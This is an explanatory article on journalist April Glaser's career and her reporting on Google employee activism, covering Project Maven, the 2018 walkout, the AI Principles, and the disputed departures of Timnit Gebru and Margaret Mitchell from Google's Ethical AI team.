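# April Glaser's Reporting on Google's AI Ethics Team and Tech Labor

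## April Glaser's career and beat

April Glaser is an American journalist who has covered the technology industry for Wired, Recode, Slate and NBC News. Before that, she campaigned for community radio and then for digital rights, and she later took a research post on internet policy at Harvard. She has written about online hate, privacy and facial recognition. Her stories most relevant to AI ethics came from her labor beat, in which she covered technology companies through the people who work for them.

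That vantage point matters because much of the restraint on corporate AI is internal. Google issued its AI Principles, rules for its own AI work, in June 2018, after workers protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used machine learning to analyze drone footage. It also paid researchers to study the harm that AI can do. Both are forms of self-regulation, in which a company controls its own conduct through internal rules, review boards and ethics staff, without outside enforcement. Outsiders struggle to judge whether self-regulation works because a company may publish its rules but rarely publishes the argument over whether a product breaks them. The people who can describe that argument are mostly its employees.

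Some of those employees at Google belonged to the Ethical AI team, which researched the social harms of AI. Margaret Mitchell and Timnit Gebru led the team together until Google fired them, and Glaser covered the firings at NBC News. Their research was part of Google's self-regulation and they were also its employees, so the dispute was both an AI ethics story and a labor story.

### Radio and digital rights

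Glaser's published biographies go back to her job at the Prometheus Radio Project, a Philadelphia nonprofit that helps local groups build radio stations. They don't say when she worked there on its campaign for low-power FM radio. Sanjay Jolly, then Prometheus's policy director, recounts the campaign's history in the Institute for Local Self-Reliance's *Transcript* of an August 2013 podcast. During the Clinton administration, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American broadcasting and telecommunications, created low-power FM licenses of 10 and 100 watts for nonprofits, schools and local agencies. The commercial broadcasters' trade group lobbied against them, with support from National Public Radio, and in 2000 Congress imposed spacing rules that kept the new stations out of every major market. Prometheus and its allies spent most of a decade getting those rules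 removed. They succeeded with the Local Community Radio Act, which President Obama signed in January 2011, according to the Prometheus Radio Project's *The Local Community Radio Act*.

Personal Democracy Forum's *April Glaser*, a speaker biography from her time at Slate, credits her with helping to build stations, organizing public participation in FCC hearings on media ownership and helping to pass the act. It also describes the act as giving all unused FM spectrum to local communities. Jolly's narrower description, that the act lifted the spacing rules and required the FCC to start issuing licenses, is safer.

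Glaser was a staff activist at the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital civil liberties group in San Francisco, where she focused on community outreach, according to Common Dreams' *April Glaser*. The main campaign in those years was for net neutrality, the principle that internet providers must treat all data on their networks equally. A July 2014 EFF newsletter, which Glaser signed for the group's Activism Team, explains the campaign's goals and reasons. That January, a federal court had found the FCC's existing rules flawed and sent the agency back to write new ones. The FCC's proposal would have let providers such as Comcast and Verizon charge websites for more reliable access to users.

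EFF wanted the FCC to first reclassify internet access from an "information service" to a "telecommunication service", because otherwise the agency would lack the authority to forbid such deals. It then wanted the FCC to commit to not applying the rest of telephone regulation to the internet, which is known as forbearance. The campaign was therefore asking for binding but narrow outside rules, along with more competition from city and community networks.

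The FCC voted for reclassification in February 2015. *The Role of the Networked Public Sphere in the U.S. Net Neutrality Policy Debate* credits "a diverse set of actors" with a central part in the agency's change of course, so it is hard to credit any one organizer with the result. Just Tech, a program of the Social Science Research Council, says in its profile *April Glaser* that Glaser led EFF's grassroots outreach and strategy on net neutrality. She also worked on privacy campaigns and helped found the Library Freedom Project, which brings privacy education to libraries.

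### From Wired to NBC News and Harvard

Glaser entered full-time journalism through a fellowship at Wired. Her next job was at Recode, a technology news site, where her beat was robots, drones and smart machines. *Recode hires Glaser to cover robots and drones* (Roush, 2016) reported that she would start on 19 September 2016. In an email to Roush, Glaser called herself "truly fascinated by my new beat", which suggests that she did not come to AI only as a critic.

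By February 2018 Glaser was writing for Slate, an online magazine. Slate's staff page, *Who We Are*, lists her as a staff writer on technology and business, and she also hosted its technology podcast, If Then. *Recently by April Glaser*, a Slate archive page, lists 20 headlines from July to early September 2019, with labor as one of several subjects. Three are clearly about work: Google's limits on what employees may say, an Amazon warehouse worker's Prime Day, and how food delivery apps handle tips. Another three concern facial recognition and doorbell cameras, and four deal with extremists online and mass shootings.

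NBC News then hired Glaser for its technology investigations team in San Francisco. Broadcasting+Cable's *Glaser Joins NBC News' Tech Investigative Team* names Olivia Solon and Cyrus Farivar as her new colleagues. She joined between September 2019 and January 2020, when Yu's *Harvard Kennedy School Shorenstein Center Announces Spring 2020 Fellows* already described her as an NBC journalist. Accounts differ slightly on when labor became her main subject. Broadcasting+Cable listed "labor and workplace culture" first among her subjects at Slate. The Shorenstein Center's *Spring 2020 Shorenstein Fellows* used the same phrase for her work at NBC, and listed AI, disinformation, online hate and social media platforms as her earlier topics. The emphasis probably shifted gradually.

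In spring 2020, while working at NBC, Glaser held her first fellowship at the Harvard Kennedy School's Shorenstein Center, which studies media and politics. The fellowship focused on internet policy and user safety, including how data profiling and weak privacy protection harm particular communities. The Centre for Investigative Journalism's *April Glaser* lists her as a speaker on a November 2020 panel about facial recognition and algorithms that governments and companies use without real accountability. After NBC, she returned to Harvard as a senior internet policy research fellow in a project on technology and social change led by researcher Joan Donovan. She held that post by March 2022, when the California radio station KPFA interviewed her about social media companies and the war in Ukraine. Ivy.fm's *Podcast appearances and mentions of april glaser* lists the interview.

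### What a tech labor beat covers

A beat is a subject that a reporter follows continuously, long enough to build up sources and notice changes. Technology reporters who cover products write about what a device or service does and whether it is worth having, and they often depend on the maker for early access. Business reporters cover revenue, deals and strategy, and usually rely on executives, investors and financial filings. Labor reporters cover how a company treats its workers and how much say those workers have in what it does, and their regular contacts are employees, contractors and organizers.

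Business, product and labor reporters can cover the same event in different ways. When a technology company wins a military contract, a business reporter asks how much the contract is worth, and a product reporter asks what the system can do. A labor reporter looks for the engineers who have to build the system and asks whether they knew its purpose and what happened to anyone who objected.

Other reporters also cover tech labor. The Markup's *Dara Kerr* describes another Oakland reporter's beat as Silicon Valley employees, gig and warehouse workers, and the ways labor is changing. Stories on this beat can start with small workplace disputes that product reviews and earnings reports would not cover. *How Google's workers are pushing for a better Google* (Abril, 2021) begins with Shannon Wait, a technician at a Google data center in South Carolina who was suspended without pay after complaining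 on Facebook that the company would not replace a water bottle with a missing cap. Wait had also raised a delay in promised hazard pay with managers.

Such reporting focuses on worker power, meaning the ability of employees and contractors to change a company's decisions by acting together. Complaints that look unrelated can stem from a lack of this power. In 2018, Google workers complained about sexual harassment, military drones and the lack of diversity, and KQED (2018) found that the common issue was power, which workers felt the company had promised but not given them. Outsiders should care about worker power because few laws govern the tech industry, so its workforce is one of the few points of leverage for people who want to change it, according to Benton Institute's *Why the Google Walkout Was a Watershed Moment in Tech*, a summary of a newspaper column.

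Some tech workers have more leverage than others. Irene Knapp, a former Google engineer, told the Los Angeles Times in 2019 that tech workers earn enough to be "uniquely privileged to take strong ethical stances." That describes a senior engineer who can find another job much better than it describes Google's contract and temporary workers. According to Logic, these workers made up more than half of the company's workforce, earned less, and ran a greater risk of retaliation if they reported harassment. A labor reporter who hears mainly from engineers will overestimate how freely people inside a company can object.

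### Protest, interviews and records

Glaser's reporting on Google and on surveillance draws on three kinds of evidence.

Anyone can check accounts of public protest, because a walkout or an open letter has a date, a list of demands and a rough number of participants, and the company usually has to respond in public. But protest reveals only the views of those who took part. After about 20,000 Google workers walked out in November 2018 over the company's handling of sexual misconduct, The Conversation's *The Google walkout is a watershed moment in 21st century labour activism* pointed out that more than seven in ten employees had not joined. A head count cannot distinguish any who disagreed from any who agreed but were afraid or busy.

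Interviews with employees, who often speak anonymously, can reveal things that protests do not, such as a complaint to human resources or a manager's order to change a paper. Wait's suspension over a Facebook post shows why a worker would want anonymity. But readers then cannot weigh the speaker's position, motives or distance from the event, and have to trust that the reporter did. Several people with the same story are better evidence than one, as long as they did not get it from each other. Even then, a dozen consistent accounts can establish that a problem exists, but not how common it is in a company with tens of thousands of staff.

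Contracts and other records don't depend on anyone's memory or goodwill. A purchase order can establish the date, parties and price of a deal, sometimes contradicting the company's public account. The reporter usually has to go back to people to learn how the customer used the product or whether anyone at the seller objected.

Worker-sourced journalism is partly a correction to reporting that relies on executives. In The Nation's *The Problem With "CEO Said a Thing" Journalism* (2026), the podcast host Paris Marx and the reporter Karl Bode criticize technology journalists for irresponsibly raising the profile of chief executives. But unhappy employees can also be wrong or self-interested, so a reporter still has to ask the company about their claims and look for a document or a second witness.

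### The advocate and the reporter

Glaser spent years arguing publicly that companies that control a communications network need outside rules. The 2014 EFF newsletter, which Glaser signed, said the FCC had a history of "being captured by the very industries it's supposed to regulate" and of ignoring public opinion. Because the newsletter stated an organization's position, it is weaker evidence of personal conviction than an essay would be. Still, someone who did that work probably didn't start covering Google's ethics program expecting self-regulation to succeed.

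Glaser has also criticized the founding vision of her former employer, EFF. The day after EFF co-founder John Perry Barlow died, Slate published her first-person essay *The Incomplete Vision of John Perry Barlow* (Glaser, 2018), on what his idea of internet freedom had left out. She wished that the internet's pioneers had joined the defense of cyberspace to "a concern for justice, human rights, and open creativity". The Parallax's *Internet freedom bard John Perry Barlow missed a big threat* was somewhat sympathetic to her argument and agreed that corporations had become perhaps a greater danger to privacy than governments.

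*Cyberspace has always been about more than just freedom*, a reply by EFF's first employee published by the R Street Institute, argues that Glaser "missed or elided" the group's early years, when it pressed private platforms to respect speech and privacy, lobbied for wider network access and had a progressive Democrat, Mitch Kapor, among its founders. By this account, her broad claim about EFF gave too much weight to one founder and his 1996 manifesto, the *Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace*. The reply refers to "Glaser and other activists", but it does not mention her job at EFF or accuse her of bias as a reporter.

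A background in advocacy is also most likely to show in news reporting through selection. It can influence which companies a reporter looks into, which workers the reporter calls and when a story feels finished. It has much less bearing on whether a contract is genuine or a named person said the quoted words. Someone who has organized people for FCC hearings knows how agencies work and whom to ask, but contacts in activist circles may also supply a one-sided set of sources. Glaser's advocacy background was public, since Slate's staff page and the Shorenstein Center's announcement both list EFF among her earlier employers. For any one story, the useful checks are whether the company had a chance to answer and whether someone outside the dispute supports the central claim.

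## Public protest at Google and Slate's coverage of it

Glaser was at Slate when Google's workers staged their two best-known protests, the campaign against Project Maven in spring 2018 and the walkout that November.

### Project Maven

Maven's software labeled people and objects in drone video because the Pentagon's analysts had more footage than they could review. Many Google employees learned that the company supplied AI for Maven only when Gizmodo reported it in March 2018. The public radio program On the Media traced the disclosure to an internal memo.

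By early April, more than 3,100 employees, including dozens of senior engineers, had signed a protest letter, according to the New York Times report in Slashdot's *Google Workers Urge CEO To Pull Out of Pentagon AI Project*. The count later passed 4,000, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software* (2018). "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war," the signers wrote to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive. They asked him to cancel the project and publish a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology.

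Management first responded by promising ethical principles. Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told a staff meeting that the company was drafting them and would take on no more work like Maven until it had them. She regretted that Google had signed the Maven contract without any, according to a Defense One report summarized by Fortune (2018). The same report quoted an unnamed senior defense official who called Maven a "pathfinder" for further Google work at the Pentagon, which gave some support to employees who suspected that more than one small contract was at stake.

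About a dozen people resigned in May, according to the Gizmodo article behind Slashdot's *Google Employees Resign in Protest Against Pentagon Contract*. Some objected to the use of AI in drone warfare, others to Google's political decisions more broadly and the damage to users' trust. A few weeks later, Kelleher (2018) wrote in Fortune that "dozens" had resigned. The smaller figure is safer because it comes from the newsroom that broke the story.

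Greene told employees on 1 June that Google would not seek to extend the contract. Harwell (2018) reported in *Google to drop Pentagon AI contract after employee objections* that the company would stop when the contract's 18-month term ended the following March. So the protesters won an end date about nine months away, and Google kept working on Maven in the meantime.

### The AI Principles

Pichai published the AI Principles on 7 June. Besides some general aims, such as avoiding unfair bias, they contained a list of AI applications that Google would not pursue:

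- technology likely to cause overall harm
- weapons, and other technology whose main purpose is to injure people
- surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms
- anything whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights

Pichai added that Google would keep working with governments and the military in other areas, including cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue.

It isn't clear that these rules would have stopped Maven. Software that labels objects in video is not a weapon, and Google could say that its main purpose was to spare analysts tedious work. But *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (Castelino, 2018) described how the military might use the labels to improve the targeting of drone strikes. Judgments could differ on whether the surveillance broke international norms, and Google would decide that itself. The employees had asked for a ban on warfare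 technology, but Google's ban was narrower and had no outside enforcement.

Bloomberg's *What Google's AI Principles Left Out* (2018) was scornful, placing Google's principles in "a golden age for hollow corporate statements" alongside a 5,000-word letter that Facebook released during its fake news scandal. EFF, Glaser's former employer, had a more practical concern about military work. It argued that society had no agreed standards for the safety of AI even in civilian use, so a company could not assume that a military customer had assessed the risks. It advised extreme caution but did not tell companies to refuse all such work.

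### If Then

Glaser gave much of her commentary on the tech workers' movement on *If Then*, the podcast she hosted with Will Oremus, Slate's senior technology writer. Labor was part of the show's premise from the start. Slate described its subject as "technology, society, and power" and promised topics ranging from fake news on Facebook to "the Uber drivers who want a job with benefits".

In an episode before the 2018 midterm elections, the hosts interviewed Paige Panter, a product manager who volunteered with the Tech Workers Coalition. According to Slate's *Tech Workers Fight Back*, the coalition had existed since 2014 but had more recently become a communications hub for workers who wanted to organize and make demands of their employers. They discussed how the employee activism had started and where it might go. Panter was the only listed guest, so listeners heard from a participant in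 the movement but not from a manager or a skeptical colleague. Glaser and Oremus later picked the interview for their best-of-2018 show.

Glaser and Oremus "don't always agree," according to PodSearch's blurb for *If Then*, which doesn't specify their disagreements. They probably didn't disagree about labor. According to episode descriptions on Ivy.fm, in December 2018 Glaser interviewed two people organizing Amazon warehouse workers in Minnesota, and two months later Oremus interviewed a journalist about the working conditions of Facebook's contract moderators. Oremus's reading recommendations were also critical of the industry and included a New Republic article on the "false promise" of Silicon Valley's quest to save the world.

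After Oremus left the show in spring 2019, Glaser continued with guest hosts. In May, the historian Mar Hicks discussed the technology industry's long aversion to organized labor and how it was clashing with worker actions at Google and Uber. In June, Oremus returned as a guest, with the New York Times opinion writer Farhad Manjoo and the editor Torie Bosch, to discuss why technology journalism had become so much more critical. Slate's *Why Tech Journalists Took Off Their Rose-Colored Glasses* said that writers who used to marvel at the new were now "holding power accountable". This account flatters the magazine's own trade, but it places Glaser's work within a general shift and makes it harder to attribute her skepticism to her years as an activist.

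### The walkout

On 31 October 2018, the day before the walkout began, the reading list at the end of If Then included a New York Times investigation, *How Google Protected Andy Rubin*. Rubin, who created the Android phone system, had left Google with a $90 million exit package after the company found a harassment claim against him credible.

The walkout started in Tokyo, where 100 people left the office at 11:10 in the morning, and spread west across time zones. *Inside Google's Civil War* (Kowitt, 2019) reports that the elevators at Google's New York offices were so full that workers took the stairs. *More Than 20,000 Google Employees Participated in Walkout Over Sexual Harassment Policy* (Segarra, 2018) reports that contractors joined as well as employees. In an article that Logic quotes, seven of the organizers described the walkout as part of something that had "been growing for a long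 time", rather than a sudden outburst over one executive.

They had five demands:

1. An end to forced arbitration in cases of harassment and discrimination.
2. A commitment to end inequality in pay and opportunity.
3. A public report on sexual harassment at the company.
4. A clear, uniform process for reporting sexual misconduct safely and anonymously.
5. A chief diversity officer who answers directly to the chief executive, and an employee representative on the board.

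Forced arbitration is a contract term that sends workers' legal claims to a private arbitrator instead of a court. It mattered so much because it also hides patterns of misconduct. Court cases are usually public, so a second victim can find out about the first. The ACLU, a civil liberties group, contrasted the payments to accused executives with the treatment of their accusers, who could not take Google to court.

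Within a week, Pichai made arbitration optional for claims of sexual harassment and assault, and promised more openness about how Google handled complaints and more support for the people who made them, according to Knowledge at Wharton, a business school program. Arbitration remained mandatory for discrimination claims at first, but in February 2019, after further pressure from employees, Google said it would end the requirement for all disputes with its own staff. It never met the demand to put an employee on the board, which would have given workers a formal share in its decisions.

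On 28 November, Glaser and Oremus discussed on If Then what employee organizing had achieved and what more of it might do. Some of the walkout's organizers were by then looking beyond the company. A year later, the Los Angeles Times found that some were fighting mandatory arbitration at the federal level, where a law would also protect workers at companies that had had no walkout.

### The ethics council and the retaliation claims

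Google's next attempt at self-regulation was an outside council to advise on AI and complement the company's internal reviews, which Kent Walker, its head of global affairs, announced on 26 March 2019. The Week's *Why Google has dropped its AI ethics board* reported that eight members were to meet four times a year. Nearly 2,500 employees signed a petition to remove Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, from the council because of her positions on transgender rights and immigration. On 4 April Google added a note to Walker (2019), *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*, saying that the council could not work "in the current environment" and that the company was ending it.

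The petitioners had asked Google to remove one member, but it scrapped the whole council and promised to find other ways of getting outside opinions. The council was a weak check because it met quarterly and could only advise, so its loss was probably small. Still, the episode suggests that workers could block a plan more easily than they could get a better one.

Later that month, two of the walkout's organizers accused Google of punishing them, Kowitt (2019) reported in *Employees Accuse Google of Retaliating Against Them for Their Organizing Efforts*. Claire Stapleton, a marketing manager at YouTube, said her manager told her she would be demoted, and that Google reversed this only after she hired a lawyer. Meredith Whittaker said that just after the council collapsed, Google told her that to stay, she would have to give up her work on AI ethics and at the AI Now Institute, a research group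 she had co-founded. Google denied retaliating and said it often reorganized teams and assignments.

Outsiders can't easily tell a punitive reassignment from a routine one. The timing and the reversal in Stapleton's case support the organizers' claim of retaliation, but only internal messages about the reasons could settle it. Stapleton and Whittaker both left Google within months. Whatever the company's motive, colleagues who saw them leave learned that organizing could be risky. Introducing an interview with Whittaker for The Markup, Angwin was careful to say that she had left "after alleging retaliation".

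### Glaser on self-regulation

Slate wrote the descriptions of these episodes for listeners, so they are much better evidence of what Glaser chose to discuss than of what she concluded. A more direct statement appeared in August 2019, when Google restricted political argument on its internal forums. Arnold (2019), in *Google*, quotes a Slate article about the change without naming its writer. Slate's archive of Glaser's work lists a story on Google's speech rules from the same summer, so the article is very probably hers.

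The piece connected worker power with self-regulation. The writer conceded that an office culture that harms workers and moderation policies that harm users may be separate problems, but argued that both came from a Silicon Valley belief that the internet "functions best with as little oversight as possible." The writer also claimed that trouble inside the office had not pushed Google to deal with harm to users until that harm became a threat to democracy and lawmakers began to talk about regulation.

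This is a more pessimistic view of worker power than one might expect from a labor reporter. On If Then that April, Glaser and Oremus had discussed evidence for it, a Bloomberg report that YouTube executives ignored employees who warned about the spread of harmful videos. Maven is evidence against it, because Google gave up that contract under pressure from its staff, with no new law in prospect. One difference may be the cost, since Maven was a small contract and YouTube makes its money by recommending videos.

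Glaser's other work also suggests that she favored outside regulation. In June 2019 she reran an interview with Senator Mark Warner, who had proposed regulations for technology companies, about what Congress could do to rein in a "largely unregulated" industry. That January she and Oremus had discussed a letter from more than 85 civil rights and racial justice groups against selling facial recognition to governments, and asked what outside pressure might add to employees' objections. This coverage fits the view in her essay on John Perry Barlow that freedom from government had left too much to companies, though it doesn't amount to a full theory of regulation.

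### In defense of internal rules and military work

In its recommendations for regulating AI, Google called self-regulation "vital" but "not enough" and asked for government guidance, including regulation. It also described its AI Principles as "concrete standards" backed by review processes. The main arguments for such rules are that a company's engineers know what a system can do long before a legislature does, and that an internal review can stop a product before anyone outside has heard of it. Published principles also give employees a text to cite against their managers.

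The rules did sometimes limit the work Google pursued. In October 2018 it withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it could not be sure the work would fit its principles. It also said it lacked some of the necessary government certifications, so the principles may only have made it easier to leave a contest it was likely to lose, but even then they had some effect on its decision.

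Supporters of military work had a stronger argument than the protesters usually allowed. Just Security pointed out that Maven was publicly acknowledged, largely "happening in the open," and aimed at a backlog of intelligence. Google defended it in April 2018 as work that could save lives, and CNAS's *Relax, Google, the Robot Army Isn't Here Yet* (2018) contrasted that defense with the company's retreat two months later. If better image analysis helps a drone crew tell a civilian from a combatant, refusing to build it could also lead to deaths. The protest also raised a question of legitimacy, since voters can remove the politicians who direct the armed forces but not a few thousand engineers in California.

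The engineers could reply that declining to do a particular job wasn't a veto, since the Pentagon was free to hire someone else. It did, and Palantir, a data analysis company, became one of Maven's main contractors. This answers the complaint about democracy fairly well, but it also means the protest had more effect on who built the system than on whether it was built.

### How long the gains lasted

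Fan (2019), a law professor, argued optimistically that technology employees could become "an important check" on their industry because they were in high demand and short supply. That check weakens when companies can easily find replacements or decide that dissent does them more harm than departures. Sum, Konvicka and colleagues (2025) were more pessimistic after interviewing 44 worker-organizers, concluding that fragmented and unstable workplaces hold organizing back despite the industry's reputation for privilege. Because organizers are the people most likely to have run into obstacles, the interviews are better evidence of what hinders a campaign than of how the average engineer feels.

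Google also became more willing to fire people. In April 2024 it dismissed dozens of workers after sit-ins against its cloud contract with the Israeli government, and Pichai told staff to keep politics out of work. Umoh (2024), in *Google's firing of employees signals growing pushback to employee activism*, saw this as part of a wider change among employers. Newspaper coverage of worker actions at Google and Microsoft suggests that clear wins, such as the end of Google's plan for a censored search engine in China (Project Dragonfly), have become rarer. Companies retaliate more, and some contracts now contain clauses that prevent cancellation under worker pressure. Newspaper coverage is an incomplete record because it misses complaints that succeed quietly.

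In February 2025 Google removed from its AI Principles the list of applications it would not pursue, which included weapons. The new version promises human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, but rules out no category of product. Google's executives argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should help them protect national security. All Tech Is Human's *A Vanishing Act* concluded that companies can abandon voluntary commitments "as market incentives shift" when nobody outside enforces them. The pledge had lasted nearly seven years, long enough to have affected real decisions, but Google dropped it when it had more reason to want military business and less reason to fear its staff.

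Google employees have kept protesting. In 2026 about 600 of them, and later about 1,000, signed a letter against the company's classified work for the Pentagon. That is a quarter as many as signed the 2018 letter against Project Maven, though the workforce had roughly doubled. The drop probably overstates the change in opinion, since signing in 2026 carried risks that few people considered in 2018. Tech Policy Press reported that another 2026 petition opposed Google's contracts with immigration authorities.

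Some workers have also begun to organize across companies. The Alphabet Workers Union, which has been open to Google's contractors as well as its employees since 2021, joined groups with members at Amazon and Microsoft in a February 2026 statement against Pentagon demands that AI companies drop major safety guardrails. Amazon Employees for Climate Justice's *Major worker organizations unite against dangerous AI demands* (2026) lists the signatories. Maven showed that when one company gives up a contract, another can take it. A joint campaign addresses that weakness, though it is harder to run than a petition inside one firm.

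## Employee accounts of discrimination and the firings of Gebru and Mitchell

Between May 2020 and March 2021, Glaser reported four stories for NBC News about Google employees who said the company neglected diversity or mishandled complaints of discrimination. The descriptions below come from other newsrooms' reports, not from NBC's pages. Many of Glaser's sources spoke anonymously, and Google disputed much of what they said. Google fired Gebru and Mitchell during the same period. The last of the four stories covered Gebru's case alongside those of other employees.

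### The end of Sojourn

The first story, on 13 May 2020, was about diversity training. Eight current and former employees told NBC that Google had been cutting its programs since 2018, according to Silicon Republic's *Staff claim Google cut diversity initiatives over fear of conservative backlash* (2020). They said the teams behind the training had shrunk, and that Google had outsourced some full-time jobs and left others unfilled. Seven sources said the company had ended Sojourn, a course on implicit racial bias and how to talk about race, and four of them said it last ran in 2018. The employees said two other courses were also gone, DEI (diversity, equity and inclusion) for Managers and Allyship 101.

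*Employees say Google cut diversity programs to make conservatives happy* (The Next Web, 2020) quotes Glaser's report that seven employees "from across a range of teams and roles" separately believed Google had made the cuts to shield itself from a conservative backlash. One said the company feared discrimination claims from right-wing white employees. Google had already faced such a claim from James Damore, an engineer it fired in 2017 over a memo that gave biological reasons for the shortage of women in engineering. Damore sued in January 2018, alleging bias against white men and conservatives, and asked the court to dismiss the case a week before NBC's story appeared.

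Google's answers were somewhat inconsistent. In Digital Trends' *Google says diversity programs not eliminated*, a spokesperson called any suggestion of cuts "false". But Google acknowledged to NBC that it had ended Sojourn, and denied only that conservative criticism was the reason. It said the course dealt mostly with American issues and was too hard to extend worldwide. Glaser noted in the story that most of Google's employees were in the United States. Google neither confirmed nor denied cutting the other two courses, but said another manager training program now covered their ideas. Pichai later said that Google "probably" had more resources invested in diversity than ever but did not directly address the courses, Business Insider reported. His statement could also be true, since a company can spend more on diversity overall and still drop its most contentious course.

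Conservative critics accepted the story but drew the opposite conclusion. NewsBusters' *Google Allegedly Reduces Diversity and Inclusion Programs to 'Shield' from Anti-Conservative Perception* (2020) called the programs "far-left" and described Damore as "patient zero" of the technology industry's bias against conservatives. In its view, Google was finally backing away from a political project. NewsBusters included Google's denial but didn't challenge the anonymous sources. Its acceptance of the alleged motive adds no evidence because it took its facts from NBC.

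### The response to the George Floyd protests

Glaser's second story followed in June 2020, after a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd and companies across the country promised to do more for their Black employees. It drew on interviews and on a message board for Google's Black employees, where "hundreds" had criticized the company for cutting anti-racism programs. According to Business Insider's *A growing number of Black Google employees are reportedly unhappy* (2020), employees said that executives had emailed them links to allyship courses that were unavailable. Internal pages on diversity reportedly redirected to the public website with Google's annual diversity report. Some people asked Google to bring back Sojourn.

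Google denied that the courses were unavailable and said employees who couldn't get a place could join a waitlist. The dispute was partly about what "unavailable" meant, since employees couldn't take a course that week if it had no open places.

The board's posts were better evidence of discontent than the May interviews. People wrote them for colleagues as events happened, and there were far more than eight of them. But employees who post in a Black employees' network are not a representative sample of Google's workforce, and the May story may have prompted some of the complaints about Sojourn.

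### The language-model paper and Gebru's departure

That autumn, a dispute over a research paper turned Google's treatment of its Black employees into an AI ethics story. Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and their coauthors had written about large language models, AI systems trained on huge amounts of text to predict and produce language. Their paper, later published as *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, argued that developers were neglecting the risks of making these models ever larger. Training them used a lot of energy. Text collected from the internet overrepresented some people's views and contained prejudices that the models would repeat. Readers could also mistake fluent output for the work of someone who understood the subject. CJR's *Google silences and then fires a Black artificial-intelligence expert* (2020) quotes the paper's conclusion that a method relying on "datasets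 too large to document is inherently risky".

According to *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*, Simonite's (2021) reconstruction for Wired, many AI researchers who read the draft found it unremarkable. But Google was already using a large language model in its search engine. In late November 2020, by Gebru's account, Megan Kacholia, a vice president, gave her about a week to retract the paper or remove her own name and those of her Google colleagues. Kacholia had told Gebru's manager, Samy Bengio, to read aloud a document listing the objections but not to send it. According to Gebru's notes, the document called the paper too bleak and claimed that Google had engineered its own uses of the technology to avoid the problems.

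Gebru wrote a six-page reply asking how she might revise the paper. Kacholia responded by asking her to confirm that she had complied. On 1 December Gebru sent two emails. In the first, she offered Kacholia to take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more open process for future research. Otherwise she would leave, once she had time to prepare her team. In the second, sent to a mailing list for women in Google Brain, the AI lab that housed the Ethical AI team, she accused Google of "silencing marginalized voices" and told colleagues to stop writing diversity documents, since there was "zero accountability".

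Kacholia rejected the deal the next day. She wrote that Gebru's employment should end sooner than Gebru had proposed, and that parts of the second email were inconsistent with what Google expected of a manager. Gebru announced on Twitter that Google had fired her, but Google maintained that she had resigned.

Both descriptions have some basis in the emails. Gebru had said she would leave if Google refused her terms, and it refused them. But she had asked for time, and Google instead cut off her account immediately, citing her conduct. In ordinary speech that is a firing, even though it began with a conditional offer to resign.

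Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI research, said the authors had submitted the paper for review a day before the deadline instead of the usual two weeks, and had ignored too much relevant research. Gebru told MIT Technology Review that the paper cited 128 sources, and that the authors had sought comments from people who built such models and from people likely to disagree. Even if Dean was right about the gaps, an editor or manager would normally send the author a list of them and ask for changes. Refusing to give Gebru the objections in writing is harder to defend than delaying a flawed paper.

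By mid-December, more than 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 outsiders had signed a petition that called the episode "unprecedented research censorship". Pichai told staff that Google had to accept responsibility for a prominent Black woman having left unhappily. Gebru complained that he had apologized for the consequences and not for what the company did.

### Mitchell's firing

Mitchell publicly blamed racism and sexism for Gebru's firing. According to Simonite's sources inside Google, she then wrote a script to retrieve notes about alleged discrimination from her corporate Gmail account. In January 2021 Google locked her out, saying she had triggered a security system. It fired her on 19 February.

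Google said its investigation had found violations of its code of conduct and security policies. It accused Mitchell of removing confidential business documents and other employees' private data. Kahn (2021) reports in *Google fires another co-lead of its A.I. ethics research group* that Mitchell said she had been scanning emails for examples of discrimination against Gebru. The Alphabet Workers Union, of which Mitchell was a member, had said at the time of the lockout that it was "concerned" about retaliation.

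The two sides agree that Mitchell ran an automated search, but they disagree about what she copied and why Google punished her so severely. She may have broken a rule, as Google says, and Google may also have fired her more readily because she had criticized it. To judge these questions, an outsider would need the logs of what she copied and a record of how Google treated similar breaches by people who had not criticized it.

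The day before the firing, Google announced that Marian Croak, a Black vice president of engineering, would oversee the Ethical AI team and its other fairness researchers. A person familiar with the change told Bloomberg that Kacholia had lost her authority over them. Croak said she wanted people to discuss disagreements over fairness "in a more diplomatic way". She reported to Dean, who had defended the paper's rejection, so the researchers still answered to him. Google also said it would grade executives on diversity goals and hire more human resources staff.

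Little of this account originated with Glaser. Gebru and Mitchell each announced their own firing on Twitter. Casey Newton's newsletter Platformer was the first to publish Gebru's email to the women's list and also published Dean's reply. Axios published Pichai's memo, and Bloomberg first reported Croak's appointment. Glaser's main original reporting on Gebru came in March 2021, when Gebru told NBC how human resources had answered earlier complaints.

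### April Curley and the therapy referrals

Glaser had earlier reported her third Google story with Char Adams, in December 2020. It covered April Curley, who had announced in a Twitter thread on 21 December that Google had fired her in September. Google hired her in 2014 to improve its relations with historically Black colleges and universities (HBCUs). She said it had never before hired an HBCU graduate straight into a key engineering job, and that interviewers treated HBCU degrees as inferior. She also said a white manager had called her Baltimore accent a disability. In her view, Google fired her because she kept objecting.

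Google had not commented when the story appeared, according to The Root's *A Second Top Black Female Employee Reveals She Was Fired From Google*. It later disputed Curley's description of her firing, as Newser's *2nd Black Woman at Google Claims Firing* noted. Curley had already made the case public when NBC's reporters covered it alongside other complaints from that year. One employee told them that Black women who challenged the status quo usually had to leave.

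Other Google employees supported Curley's claim about how Google ranked colleges. In motoring.co.za's *This might be why there are few Black engineers in Big Tech*, they recalled that the university recruiting division called HBCUs "long tail" schools because the schools might take a long time to produce many qualified graduates. Their accounts are weaker evidence of why Google fired her.

The fourth story, in March 2021, had the most sources and the most specific allegation, that human resources suggested therapy or medical leave to employees who reported racism or sexism. Gizmodo Australia counted 11 people, including Gebru and Curley, who described this happening to them, and another 12 current and former employees who confirmed that it was common practice. IT Pro's *Google under fire for 'problematic' response to employee racism complaints* put the number of people told to take leave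 at ten. The counts may differ because Gebru described being offered therapy resources, not leave.

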